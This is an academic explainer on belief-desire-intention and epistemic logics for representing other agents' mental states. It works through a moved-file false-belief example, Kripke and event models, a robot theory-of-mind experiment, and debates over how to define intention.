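# Belief-desire-intention logics for representing the mental states of other AI agents

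## Why does describing another agent's mind need a special logic?

Belief-desire-intention logics are formal languages for reasoning about what agents believe, want and intend to do. Each starts from an ordinary logic, with its "and", "not" and "if", and adds operators for phrases such as "agent a believes that", "agent a desires that", "agent a intends that" and, in some versions, "agent a tells agent b that". Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, trace the first ones to Phil Cohen and Hector Levesque and, at about the same time, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff. Both pairs wanted to make a philosopher's theory of planning exact enough to describe an artificial agent. The same operators can help an agent reason about other agents, because what another agent will do next depends on what it believes and what it is trying to achieve.

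Philosophers call the states behind these operators propositional attitudes, meaning mental states directed at a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. "Galileo believes that the earth moves" reports one of them. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world and are false when they don't, whereas a desire is unsatisfied until the world fits it. People predict each other's behavior by combining beliefs and desires. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party, so anyone who knows this will expect Jay to stay away. Someone else who knows what that observer knows can predict that the observer will expect this.

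These logics can be used without deciding whether a program has beliefs in the sense that a person does. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, treat the attitudes as tools of abstraction. One can consistently describe a light switch as an agent that passes current whenever it believes someone wants current, but this is no help because the mechanism is simpler to describe. For a complex system, the mechanical description may be too long to use, and a description in terms of beliefs and aims can then be the shortest one that works.

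### Why intention is on the list

The logicians took up the theory of intention in Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intention as more than a combination of beliefs and desires. Bratman rejected a common view in the philosophy of action, on which intending to fly home on Sunday is just having some suitable combination of wants and beliefs about doing so. People settle things in advance, and sometimes, as Bratman points out in *Two Faces of Intention*, they settle on one of several options that look equally attractive given everything they want and believe. From then on, the plan guides what they do in a way that the earlier wants and beliefs did not.

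In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons to plan ahead instead of deciding everything as it comes up. Deliberation takes time, and there may be little of it when the moment to act arrives. People also have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, which is hard if nothing is fixed until the last minute.

Bratman gives the example of intending to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, which means he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without weighing its merits. He then chooses between a cab and a bus based on his ordinary wants and his beliefs about speed, convenience and cost. His earlier intentions have both raised the problem and limited the solutions he considers, and his choice of a cab fills in part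 of an incomplete plan. At six o'clock, he will normally at least try to get the cab. Meyer and colleagues express this last feature by saying that an intention controls conduct, whereas a desire is only a potential influence on it.

Partial plans are an advantage here because an agent cannot foresee enough to make detailed ones worth the trouble. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) built the theory into a design for an artificial agent in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. They observe that a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan merely to buy the book, because a credit card would do. Their agent runs a quick compatibility check on each new option before comparing options in detail.

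None of this would work if agents dropped their intentions whenever something changed. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and, on the way there, learns of a string quartet playing the same night. If an intention is like an interim report on what looks best at present, as the philosopher Donald Davidson suggested, they have no particular reason to stick to it once the facts look different. Bratman replies that thinking again takes time and can upset other plans that already assume the theatre. It is therefore sometimes reasonable to go on to the theatre even though a fresh comparison would have favoured the quartet, because the quartet's advantage would have been too small to justify the time and disruption. This seems to be the best argument for treating intention as a separate state, since what it is reasonable to do now depends partly on what one settled earlier.

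It is less clear when an agent may give up an intention. Meyer and colleagues allow it when the agent has achieved the aim, believes it impossible, or has dropped a larger intention that this one served. Yet in their example of a plan to visit Paris in spring, the traveller may also cancel because of an invitation to speak at an important conference, which does not make Paris impossible. Bratman's version, in which a relevant change in belief or desire can reopen the question, is looser and fits the example better.

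### The moved file

We will use one example throughout. Two software agents, a and b, share a file store. Both watch a user put file f in folder 1. Then b goes offline, and while it is away, a moves f to folder 2. When b comes back and wants f, where will it look?

Agent b will look for the file in folder 1. To work that out, a has to distinguish where the file is from where b believes it is, which a could easily confuse.

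The story has the form of the false-belief task, a psychological test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. According to their abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, children between three and nine watched a character put an object in one place, then saw it moved to another while the character was away. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's version, Jill leaves a toy in a drawer and someone moves it to a cupboard. Older children say that Jill will look in the drawer, while younger ones consistently say the cupboard, where the toy really is. Children everywhere go from the wrong answer to the right one, typically in the preschool years. Researchers still dispute whether infants have some earlier grasp of false belief, and they doubt that apes have any.

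The test is informative only if the belief is false. Bloom and German (2000), crediting Daniel Dennett among others, point out that if the chocolate is in the basket and B is hungry, an observer can predict that B will go to the basket just by knowing where the chocolate is, without considering B's mind. Likewise, if nobody had moved f, a could have predicted b's behaviour from the state of the file store alone.

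### Where ordinary logic goes wrong

The standard tool for stating facts exactly is first-order logic, which has names for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, an equality sign, and the quantifiers "all" and "some". In(f, folder2) puts f in folder 2. It is natural to try "believes" as one more predicate, a relation between an agent and the thing it believes:

Believes(b, In(f, folder1))

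Wooldridge and Jennings find two faults in this kind of formula. The first is that it is ill-formed, because a predicate applies to terms, which name objects, and In(f, folder1) is a statement. Letting statements have names could fix this, but it would not fix the second, deeper fault. First-order logic lets equals replace equals anywhere, which gives wrong results inside a belief. Zeus and Jupiter are the same god, but a person can believe that Cronos is the father of Zeus without believing that Cronos is the father of Jupiter.

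*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses the following example to derive a contradiction in five lines. An investigator, agent a, knows that the knife's owner is the killer but does not know who owns the knife. The owner is Moe.

1. Knows(a, Killer(owner(knife))). Given.
2. ¬Knows(a, Killer(Moe)). Given.
3. Moe = owner(knife). Given.
4. Knows(a, Killer(Moe)). From 1 and 3, replacing equals by equals.
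5. Contradiction, from 2 and 4.

The three premises describe an ordinary situation and can all be true together, but the step to line 4 is wrong. In first-order logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an agent that modelled its neighbours in this way could "prove" any claim about them.

The same error occurs with the moved file. Let loc(f) be the folder that holds f. When b returns, b trivially believes that f is in whatever folder holds it, so Believes(b, In(f, loc(f))). In fact, loc(f) = folder2. Substituting equals for equals gives Believes(b, In(f, folder2)), so a would expect b to go straight to folder 2. Younger children give the same answer about Jill, and here a single rule of logic is enough to produce it.

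Logicians call a context like the inside of "a knows that ..." intensional, because replacing a term there with another term for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. Ordinary first-order logic is extensional, so only what the terms stand for matters. It also treats whole sentences this way, so the truth of "p and q" depends only on whether p and q are true. The truth of "b believes that p" depends on more than whether p is true. For example, "f is a file" and "f is in folder 2" are both true, but b believes only one of them.

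"Intensional" is easily confused with "intentional", which has two uses. In everyday speech, "intentional" refers to intending. Philosophers of mind also use it for the "aboutness" of mental states, so a belief that Melbourne is beautiful is intentional because it is about Melbourne, although nobody intends anything by having it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord separate the terms by noting that the operator for intention is intensional, as are the operators for belief, desire and perception.

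The knife argument doesn't quite prove that first-order logic has to be abandoned. Decades earlier, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had proposed an answer in *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions* (1979), which keeps the logic as it is and adds concepts to its domain of objects. Suppose Pat knows Mike's telephone number, and Mary happens to have the same number. McCarthy treats the number and the concept of Mike's number as separate objects, and the knowing relation holds between Pat and the concept. Mary's number equals Mike's, but the concept of Mary's number is a different concept, so one can't be substituted for the other and it doesn't follow that Pat knows Mary's number.

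McCarthy's approach needs a second "and", "not" and "equals" that work on concepts, with axioms to tie each to the ordinary one, and it leaves open what a concept is. Other researchers have kept to first-order logic by giving formulas names and treating belief as a predicate of those names. Wooldridge and Jennings warn that such systems tend to fall into inconsistency, although several researchers found ways to restore consistency in the 1980s. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord likewise refer to a series of stronger first-order schemes that still yield contradictions. The knife argument therefore rules out the naive belief predicate but leaves several possible repairs. The logics that follow change the grammar by making "believes" an operator instead of a predicate.

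### Beliefs about beliefs

An operator attaches to a formula and yields another formula, much as "not" does. B_a φ means "a believes φ", where φ can be any formula, and B(a,t,φ) adds the time t. K, D, I, P and S work in the same way for knowing, desiring, intending, perceiving and saying. Since B_b φ is itself a formula, a second operator can go in front of it. That is all there is to nesting, and the moved file needs it straight away:

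- B_a In(f, folder2): a believes, correctly, that f is in folder 2.
- B_b In(f, folder1): b believes, wrongly, that f is in folder 1.
- B_a B_b In(f, folder1): a believes that b believes that f is in folder 1.
- B_b B_a In(f, folder1): b believes that a believes that f is in folder 1.

Agent a needs the third line for its prediction. It is a true belief about a false one, and a can hold it alongside the first line without contradiction. The last line holds if b noticed a watching at the start and has no reason to suspect that the file was moved. In that case, b is wrong about both the file and a. Dennett calls a system with beliefs about beliefs a second-order intentional system, and one can add further orders as the case requires.

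Changing the order of the operators in a formula can greatly change its meaning. ¬B_b In(f, folder2) is true even if agent b has never considered folder 2, whereas B_b ¬In(f, folder2) is true only if b has ruled folder 2 out. Likewise, B_b ∃x In(f, x) means that b believes f is in some folder, while ∃x B_b In(f, x) means that there is a particular folder b believes f is in. If b has just learned that f has moved, but not where, only the first of these is true.

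With desire added, a can also represent that b wants the file, written B_a D_b Has(b, f). From this and b's belief about folder 1, a should conclude that b intends to open folder 1. The operators can express the premises and the conclusion, but a also needs rules to derive the conclusion, and none have been given so far.

### What one can derive and what the formulas mean

*Cognitive Calculi*, a page from the RAIR Lab, the Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute group that includes Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, describes a logical system as a language, a set of inference rules, and a semantics. The rules make up the proof system. They operate on the shapes of formulas, so a machine can apply them without any notion of what the formulas are about. For example, one rule derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. Γ ⊢ φ means that one can derive φ from the formulas in Γ. A semantics gives the formulas their meaning,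 usually by stating the conditions under which each is true. For example, φ ∧ ψ is true when φ and ψ are both true. The truth of B_b φ, which means that b believes φ, can't be determined in the same way, because whether φ is true does not settle whether b believes it. Logicians have tried two other ways to give "believes" a meaning.

One answer uses possible worlds. Wooldridge and Jennings explain it with a poker player who writes each possible deal of the cards on a separate sheet of paper and throws away the sheets that conflict with what she knows. The remaining sheets are the worlds still open to her, and she believes whatever is true on all of them. An accessibility relation links each world to the worlds that an agent treats as possible there. In every world open to b after its return, f is in folder 1, so b believes that f is in folder 1. The worlds describe b's belief from outside,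 and b need not store them in its memory. Possible worlds also solve the knife puzzle. In each world open to the investigator, the owner of the knife is the killer, but the owner is a different person in different worlds, so lines 1 to 3 are all true and line 4 is false.

The other answer uses inference rules instead of possible worlds to define the meaning of the operators, an approach that philosophers of logic call proof-theoretic semantics. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use it in the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic with operators for mental states and obligations. On this view, understanding "believes" means knowing what one may infer a belief from and what one may infer from it. In their calculus, perceiving something leads to knowing it, and knowing it leads to believing it, so b's belief about folder 1 can be traced to what b saw before it went offline. One may also infer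 φ from "b knows φ", but not from "b believes φ", so b can be wrong about the file. In the knife example, no rule allows substituting equals inside K, so the investigator can reach line 4 only by also coming to know line 3.

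## How do possible-worlds models represent what agents believe about each other?

To calculate with the possible-worlds account of belief, logicians use a model M, usually called a Kripke model after the logician Saul Kripke. M has three parts. W is a set of worlds. R gives each agent an accessibility relation, which can be pictured as arrows from each world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. The notation w R_b v means that agent b has an arrow from w to v. The valuation V lists the basic facts that hold in each world.

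Write M, w ⊨ φ for "φ is true at world w of M". The truth conditions are then:

- M, w ⊨ p, for a basic fact p, when V lists p at w.
- M, w ⊨ ¬φ when φ is not true at w.
- M, w ⊨ φ ∧ ψ when φ and ψ are both true at w.
- M, w ⊨ B_a φ when φ is true at every world v such that w R_a v.

Only the truth condition for B_a φ depends on worlds other than w. It does not require φ to be true at w, so beliefs can be false. It also covers nested beliefs, because φ can itself begin with a belief operator.

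### The moved file in two worlds

Let in1 mean that f is in folder 1 and in2 that f is in folder 2. After a has moved the file, two worlds and four arrows are enough:

- World w0, the actual one: in2.
- World w1: in1.
- Arrows for a: w0 → w0 and w1 → w1.
- Arrows for b: w0 → w1 and w1 → w1.

B_b in1 is true at w0 because b's only arrow from w0 leads to w1, where in1 is true. So b believes that f is in folder 1. B_a B_b in1 is true at w0 because a's only arrow from w0 loops back to w0, where B_b in1 is true. So a believes that b believes that f is in folder 1. B_a in2 is also true at w0, because in2 is true there. B_b B_a in1 is true at w0 because b's arrow leads to w1, where B_a in1 is true. At w0, a does not regard w1 as possible, but the model must still include a's arrow from w1, because that arrow determines what b believes a believes.

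In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander draws the same picture for the Sally-Anne task, a false-belief test in which Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is out of the room.

### Conditions on the arrows

A model can have any arrangement of arrows, and some arrangements represent agents with odd beliefs. Logicians rule these out with axioms, each of which corresponds to a condition on the arrows. The standard logic of belief, KD45, is named after the four axioms in the upper rows of this table. Axiom T applies only to knowledge. The table follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019).

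| Axiom | Formula | Condition on the agent's arrows |
|---|---|---|
| K | B_a(φ → ψ) → (B_a φ → B_a ψ) | none |
| D | B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ | serial: at least one arrow leaves every world |
| 4 | B_a φ → B_a B_a φ | transitive: if w → v and v → u, then w → u |
| 5 | ¬B_a φ → B_a ¬B_a φ | Euclidean: if w → v and w → u, then v → u |
| T | K_a φ → φ | reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself |

K holds in every Kripke model and leads to the problem of logical omniscience, in which an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. D makes beliefs consistent by requiring at least one arrow from every world. If no arrow left w, then φ and ¬φ would both be vacuously true at every world accessible from w, and a would believe both.

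Axioms 4 and 5 make an agent aware of what it does and does not believe. Axiom 4 can fail if arrows run from w to v and from v to u but not from w to u. If p is false only at u, agent a believes p at w but not at v, so at w it does not believe that it believes p. Adding an arrow from w to u removes the counterexample, because a then no longer believes p at w. Axiom 5 can fail if arrows run from w to both v and u but not from v to u. If p is again false only at u, a does not believe p at w but does at v, so at w it does not believe that it lacks this belief.

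The two-world model meets the conditions for D, 4 and 5, but not for T, because b has no arrow from w0 to itself. Adding one would make b regard folder 2 as possible, and B_b in1 would become false. With a reflexive relation, the worlds an agent considers possible always include the actual one, so whatever holds in all of them is true. That is right for knowledge, but it would rule out b's false belief.

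The difference also affects what an agent can learn from what another agent knows or believes. As Bolander recounts, Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* set up this approach, observed that knowledge passes from one agent to another. If a knows that b knows φ, then a knows φ. Belief does not pass on in this way, since a could then never think b mistaken. The converse principle, that a believes b to believe whatever a believes, is just as damaging. An agent that followed it would expect b to look in folder 2, making the same mistake as the younger children in the false-belief test.

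Philosophers accept some of these axioms more readily than others. Hintikka accepted 4 for both knowledge and belief but rejected 5 for knowledge. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues against 4 for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation. Computer scientists commonly use KD45 for belief, as Meyer and colleagues report of Cohen and Levesque's logic, and they often pair it with S5, a logic of knowledge that includes both T and 5. The pairing causes trouble in the moved-file example if one adds the natural principle that agents believe what they know. Presumably b believes not only that f is in folder 1 but that it knows this:

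1. B_b K_b in1. Given.
2. ¬K_b in1. From T, because in1 is false.
3. K_b ¬K_b in1. From 2, by axiom 5 for knowledge.
4. B_b ¬K_b in1. From 3, because agents believe what they know.
5. Lines 1 and 4 give b contradictory beliefs, which D forbids.

This is a case of a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Voorbraak (1993). Under these principles, anyone who believes that they know something does know it. At least one principle has to be dropped, and axiom 5 for knowledge seems the best candidate. Agent b does not know where the file is, and nothing available to it offline could reveal that it doesn't know.

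### Common knowledge

Before b went offline, both agents saw f arrive in folder 1, and each saw the other watching. A model of that moment needs only one world, u, where in1 is true, with a loop for each agent. The file's location is common knowledge, meaning that both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Conventions seem to depend on common knowledge. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that a driver at a traffic light relies on other drivers knowing that red means stop, and on their knowing that everyone knows it.

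For two agents a and b, "everybody knows φ" is K_a φ ∧ K_b φ, abbreviated E φ. Repeating E gives E E φ, E E E φ and so on, but no finite number of repetitions guarantees common knowledge, because an agent may still have doubts at the next level. The language doesn't allow an infinite conjunction of these formulas, so logicians add an operator C for common knowledge. C φ is true at w when φ is true at every world reachable from w by following zero or more arrows of any agents in the group.

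Bolander defines common belief in the same way. Because this definition counts paths with no arrows, it has the odd effect that a group can't share a false common belief. Requiring at least one arrow would be more natural for belief. Under either definition, once a has moved the file, in2 is not common belief at w0, because b's arrow leads to w1, where in2 is false. But B_b C in1 is true at w0, since no arrow leads from w1 to any other world. This means that b thinks the two agents still agree about where the file is.

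### Events that only some agents see

The two-world model describes a single moment, and its arrows have so far been drawn by hand. Dynamic epistemic logic computes the model after an event from the model before it. It represents what happens with an event model, which is much like a Kripke model but has events in place of worlds. Each event has a precondition, which must be true for the event to occur, and a postcondition, which specifies what the event changes. An arrow for b from event e to event e′ means that when e occurs, b considers it possible that e′ is occurring.

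For a's moving the file, there are two events:

- *Move*, the actual event: no precondition, and a postcondition that makes in1 false and in2 true.
- *Nothing*: no precondition and no change.
- Arrows for a: *move* → *move* and *nothing* → *nothing*.
- Arrows for b: *move* → *nothing* and *nothing* → *nothing*.

An operation called the product update combines the two models. It pairs every world with every event whose precondition holds there. Each pair becomes a new world, which keeps the old world's facts except those the event changes. An agent has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, e′) exactly when it has arrows from w to v and from e to e′.

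Starting from the single world u, this gives two worlds, (u, *move*), where f is in folder 2, and (u, *nothing*), where f is still in folder 1. Agent a has a loop at each. Agent b has a loop at u and an arrow from *move* to *nothing*, so it has an arrow from (u, *move*) to (u, *nothing*), where it also has a loop. This is the two-world model above.

Different arrows between the events represent agents with different information about what happened. In an example in *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026), Anne may or may not read a letter that settles whether p is true. Anne knows whether she left it shut, read that p, or read that ¬p, but Bob cannot tell which happened. Agent b might have similar suspicions about the file. If b's arrows run from each of the two events to both events, b returns believing that f is in one of the two folders but has no belief about which one.

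### Bolander's formalisation

An event model of this kind specifies who observes the action, and Bolander shows how this goes wrong. Suppose we formalise the Sally-Anne story with a transfer that Sally does not see, then delete the step in which she leaves the room. Sally still ends up believing that the marble is in the basket, although she was in the room when it was moved. Whether someone sees an action depends on the situation in which it happens, so this information should be in the state, not in the description of the action.

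Bolander's repair has two parts. The language gets new basic facts of the form Sees(b, a), meaning that b observes whatever a does, and the arrows in an event model get conditions. When a acts, b has a loop at the actual event if Sees(b, a) is true and an arrow to *nothing* if it is false. One general event model then covers any action by any agent, and a similar one covers changes in who sees whom. The moved file becomes a starting world, in which in1, Sees(a, b) and Sees(b, a) are true, followed by three actions:

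1. b goes offline: Sees(a, b) and Sees(b, a) become false.
2. a moves f: in1 becomes false and in2 becomes true.
3. b returns: Sees(a, b) and Sees(b, a) become true.

Without action 1, b sees the move and ends with a true belief.

The conditions matter more for beliefs about beliefs. In Bolander's harder example, the second-order chocolate task, John puts chocolate in a drawer, leaves, and secretly watches through a window as Mary moves it to a box. The question is where Mary believes that John believes it to be. For the file store, suppose that b only seems to be offline and is reading a log of everything a does. Before the move, the model has two worlds in which f is in folder 1. They differ only in whether b is watching, and a regards only the unwatched one as possible. The move turns them into three:

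- x0, the actual world: in2, with b watching. Agent b has a loop here, and a has an arrow to x1.
- x1: in2, with b not watching. Agent a has a loop here, and b has an arrow to x2.
- x2: in1, with b not watching. Both agents have loops.

Both agents now correctly believe that f is in folder 2, but a believes that b believes it is in folder 1, since following a's arrow and then b's leads to a world where f is in folder 1. The file is in the same folder in worlds x0 and x1, but the model needs both because b's beliefs differ between them.

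Bolander proves that an ordinary event model needs at least three events to produce this result from the state before the move. The three-event model that works is arranged just like x0, x1 and x2, so whoever wrote it down would already have worked out the answer. With conditions on the arrows, the same two-event model works for both stories. For n agents, an ordinary event model of Bolander's general action needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 events, which is 513 for ten agents, while the model with conditions on the arrows always has two.

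Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl (2025), in *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)*, take this further by putting a condition at both ends of each arrow. They prove that such models can describe the same updates as ordinary event models, are never more than linearly larger, and can be exponentially smaller. They use these models to represent attention, so that an agent can be present and still miss part of what happens. In their example, Ann reads a job applicant's CV but attends only to the publications. She learns about those but forms no belief about the applicant's contributions to diversity, and an AI agent checking for bias does not know what she learned. This seems closer to real software than Sees(b, a), since an agent may be online but monitoring only some folders.

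Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada's *Towards a logical formalisation of Theory of Mind* represents beliefs without arrows between worlds. They doubt that real agents hold models containing every alternative that everyone considers possible. Their model stores a timeline that records where things were and who could see what at each stage. To find out whether a believes that b believes f is in folder 1, one goes back to the latest stage at which a saw b and b saw f, and checks where f was. This gives the same answer for the moved file as the possible-worlds model, but with a more limited notion of belief, in which agents assume that things have stayed as they last saw them.

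### A robot that keeps track of beliefs

Dissing and Bolander, in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, implement the formalism on a humanoid Pepper robot. Two people stand behind a table with three coloured cubes and three numbered boxes, and they may move cubes and enter or leave the room. Two cameras track faces, body poses and printed markers on the objects. The software registers a pick-up when a hand comes close enough to a cube, and a placement when the cube then disappears at the opening of a box. It updates the model after each action, assuming that people who are in the room together see what the others do. To answer "Where does A believe the red cube is?", the program looks for a box x such that B_A In(cube, x) is true in the current model.

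Fifty people unfamiliar with the robot acted as Sally and Anne in 25 experiments, and the robot answered correctly about their false beliefs every time. But in most runs, participants had to repeat at least one action because the cameras had missed it, often because someone had moved a cube too fast. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would work without these repeats. It is also a weak test of the logic, because the right answer follows by calculation from a correct list of actions.

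Dissing and Bolander devised the higher-order test on paper, then acted it out without changing the program. The red cube starts in box 1, and A, B and C are all present. A leaves. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves. C moves it back to box 1. A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again. Both A and B now correctly believe that the cube is in box 2, although B is right only by luck. But each believes that the other thinks it is in box 1. The robot answered correctly, and Dissing and Bolander believe it was the first to pass a higher-order false-belief task. Each update makes two copies of every world, one for those who saw the action and one for those who did not, so the ten actions would turn one world into 1,024. The program drops the worlds that cannot be reached by following arrows from the actual one, which leaves four.

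The robot also acts on these beliefs. If someone reaches for a box that they wrongly believe contains a cube, the robot tells them where the cube is now, but it stays silent if their belief is correct. In the moved-file example, a would help b by doing the same. However, the model treats the robot's own view as the actual world, so it cannot represent the possibility that the robot is wrong.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) apply the same calculation to language models in *DEL-ToM*. They generated 20,000 stories about moved objects and used a dynamic epistemic logic simulator to compute the correct beliefs after every sentence. They trained a verifier on these labels to score each step of a language model's reasoning, then had small models produce up to 1,024 attempts per question and used the scores to choose an answer. Average accuracy on questions from beliefs of order zero (where the object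 really is) to order four rose from 47.4 to 81.0 percent for Llama3.2-3B, and from 75.1 to 84.5 percent for Qwen3-4B. The verifier was an eight-billion-parameter model, larger than any of the models whose reasoning it scored, and the test stories were of the same kind as the training stories. The logic provides the labels, which are correct by construction and need no human annotators.

### When b opens the folder

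The calculations so far stop before b opens folder 1 and finds nothing there. We can model this discovery as a single event that both agents see, with precondition ¬in1. The event removes w1, where the precondition is false, and leaves only w0. Since b's only arrow from w0 led to w1, b now has no arrows. Its accessibility relation is therefore no longer serial, and b counts as believing everything, including contradictions.

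Bolander points out that the same would happen to Sally if Anne truthfully announced where the marble was, which is one reason the formalisation leaves announcements out. Researchers are still working on this problem. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) describes dynamic epistemic logic as a quasi standard in this field and deals with how agents should revise beliefs that an action has shown to be false. Dissing and Bolander expect to need plausibility models, which Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets developed. In these, an agent ranks the worlds and believes whatever is true in the ones it finds most plausible. Agent b would rank w1 above w0 without ruling w0 out, so when folder 1 turned out to be empty, b would fall back on w0 and look in folder 2.

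## How is intention related to belief and desire?

When b finds folder 1 empty, it will go on to folder 2 only if it still intends to fetch f. To predict b's next step, a therefore needs to know what would make b give up. Bratman held that intention cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires, and the logicians who formalised his theory treated this claim differently. *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines intention using belief, preference, action and time, while *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) gives intention its own operator. The two approaches differ on when an agent will drop an intention and whether it intends the side effects of its actions.

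### Defining intention

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a possible world is a whole history, a single line of events running from the past into the future. F φ means that φ is true now or at some later time, and G φ means that φ is true now and at all later times. Belief obeys KD45. From the histories that b believes possible, b selects some that it prefers, and Pref_b φ is true when φ is true in all of these. Meyer and colleagues give a slightly simplified version of the definition, which has three steps:

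- Achievement goal: AGoal_b φ = Pref_b F φ ∧ B_b ¬φ
- Persistent goal: PGoal_b φ = AGoal_b φ ∧ (AGoal_b φ U (B_b φ ∨ B_b G ¬φ))
- Intention: I_b φ = PGoal_b φ ∧ B_b F ∃α Does_b(α, φ)

U means "until", and Does_b(α, φ) means that b does α next and φ is true afterwards.

Let *has* mean that b has f. When b comes back online, it prefers histories in which it eventually gets f and believes that it doesn't have f yet, so *has* is an achievement goal. The goal is persistent if b keeps it until it believes either that it has f or that it never will. b intends *has* if it also believes that it will do something that gets it f, such as opening folder 1.

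On this definition, finding folder 1 empty gives b no reason to drop its goal, because b believes neither that it has f nor that it never will. If b now thinks that f is in folder 2 and expects to get it there, it also keeps its intention. But if b had intended specifically to take f out of folder 1, then unless it expected someone to put f back, it would now believe that this can never happen and would give up. Both intentions would have led b to open folder 1, so a cannot tell which one b had by watching it up to that point.

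Cohen and Levesque also allow an agent to drop a goal when its reason for having the goal disappears. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, a student who comes home late without a key plans to climb over the wall, but drops the plan when another student opens the door. The formal version adds a third way to drop a goal, an unspecified condition q. For b, q might be that the user no longer needs f. Leaving q unspecified makes the definition more realistic, but a can predict very little without knowing b's reasons.

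Preferred histories are always among those the agent believes possible, so B_b φ → Pref_b φ is valid. This means that b "prefers" whatever it regards as unavoidable, which is a strange use of the word. Requiring the agent to believe that its goal is currently false removes many of the odd cases, but not all. The lecture slides *Individual and Collective Intentionality* (Herzig and Lorini 2009) give the example of someone who eats breakfast just before sunrise. This person believes that the sun will rise, and therefore prefers it, and also believes that it hasn't risen yet. They will keep this goal until they see the sun, and they believe that they will eat breakfast and that the sun will be up afterwards. According to the definition, they intend the sun to rise.

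### Does the patient intend the pain?

Someone who intends to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt, but it seems wrong to say that they intend the pain. The difference affects what they do next. If the filling turned out to be painless, a patient who intended the pain would look for another way to get it. Similarly, suppose that when b fetches file f, this locks f for everyone else. If the lock fails, a should expect b to try locking f again only if b intended the lock.

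Cohen and Levesque use persistence to distinguish what an agent intends from the side effects she only expects. Suppose a patient who expects pain at the dentist learns before her appointment that the dentist uses an anaesthetic. She stops expecting pain, and some of the histories she now prefers do not contain it. She has dropped pain as a goal without believing that she is in pain or that she will never be in pain again, so it was not a persistent goal, and she did not intend it.

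Rao and Georgeff object that this works only because the patient changes her mind. Suppose instead that she never stops believing that fillings hurt. Let *fill* mean that she has the filling and *pain* mean that she is in pain. She intends *fill*, believes she is free of pain until the filling, and gets the filling.

1. Pref F fill. From her intention.
2. B G(fill → pain). Given, and true at every moment.
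3. Pref G(fill → pain). From 2, because she prefers whatever she believes.
4. Pref F pain. From 1 and 3.
5. AGoal pain. From 4 and her belief that she is not in pain now.
6. PGoal pain. Lines 1 to 5 stay true until she believes that she has had the filling, and by line 2 she then believes that she is in pain.
7. I pain. From 6, because she believes that she will do something that gets her the filling, and so the pain.

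So she intends the pain after all. However, the master's thesis *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel 2005) lists the corresponding general principle for persistent goals as invalid, even when the agent always believes that one thing always brings about the other. This is also correct, because the derivation assumed that the filling goes ahead. If the patient comes to believe that she will never get the filling, she drops that goal and can also drop the goal of being in pain. The pain is then not a persistent goal, because she can drop it without believing that she will never be in pain.

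Together, these results seem worse for the definition than either one alone. Whether the patient intends the pain today depends on whether the dentist cancels next week, because the formula for persistence describes what the agent will actually do as well as its present state of mind. Creel notes that an agent need not be aware of this part of the definition, and so may be wrong about its own commitments. The definition also means that agent a could know all of b's present beliefs and preferences and still not know what b intends.

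### Singh's objections

The computer scientist Munindar Singh published the best-known critique of the theory in 1992. One of its targets is a theorem of Cohen and Levesque's about when persistent goals come true. According to Creel, Singh's counterexample has an agent whose persistent goal is that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. The agent never comes to believe that this will never happen, and whenever it believes that Kohl is on the summit, he is. The theory also contains an assumption that no agent keeps an unfulfilled goal forever. The argument then runs as follows:

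1. The agent has the persistent goal that Kohl be on Everest. Given.
2. At some point it will drop this goal. From the assumption that no goal lasts forever.
3. Before dropping it, the agent will believe either that Kohl is on Everest or that he never will be. From 1, by the definition of a persistent goal.
4. It never believes that he never will be. Given.
5. So it will at some point believe that Kohl is on Everest. From 2, 3 and 4.
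6. So Kohl will be on Everest. From 5, because the agent's beliefs on this matter are true.

Nobody has done anything to get Kohl up the mountain, and he doesn't need to know about the goal. By the same reasoning, b could get f just by wanting it persistently and never losing hope, without opening a folder. The premise about true beliefs is quite plausible in b's case, since b can presumably tell whether it has a file. The problem is line 2, which was meant to rule out agents that try or put things off forever, but also rules out the possible history in which an agent waits forever in vain.

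Singh's other objections concern intentions to act, which Cohen and Levesque define separately. To intend an action α is to have the persistent goal of having just done α after believing that one was about to do it. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal is currently false. Suppose b asks the file store to open folder 1, the request times out, and b wants to send the same request again. Since b believes it has just sent the request on purpose, it can't intend to send it again under this definition.

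Singh also describes an agent that runs a cafeteria and has two orders, one for tea and one for coffee. The agent picks up a cup without having decided which drink to pour first. To fulfill its intention of serving tea, it must have believed, before picking up the cup, that it was about to pick up a cup, pour tea and take it to the table. It didn't believe this about either drink, so serving the first one fulfills neither intention. Any agent that decides as it goes along has this problem.

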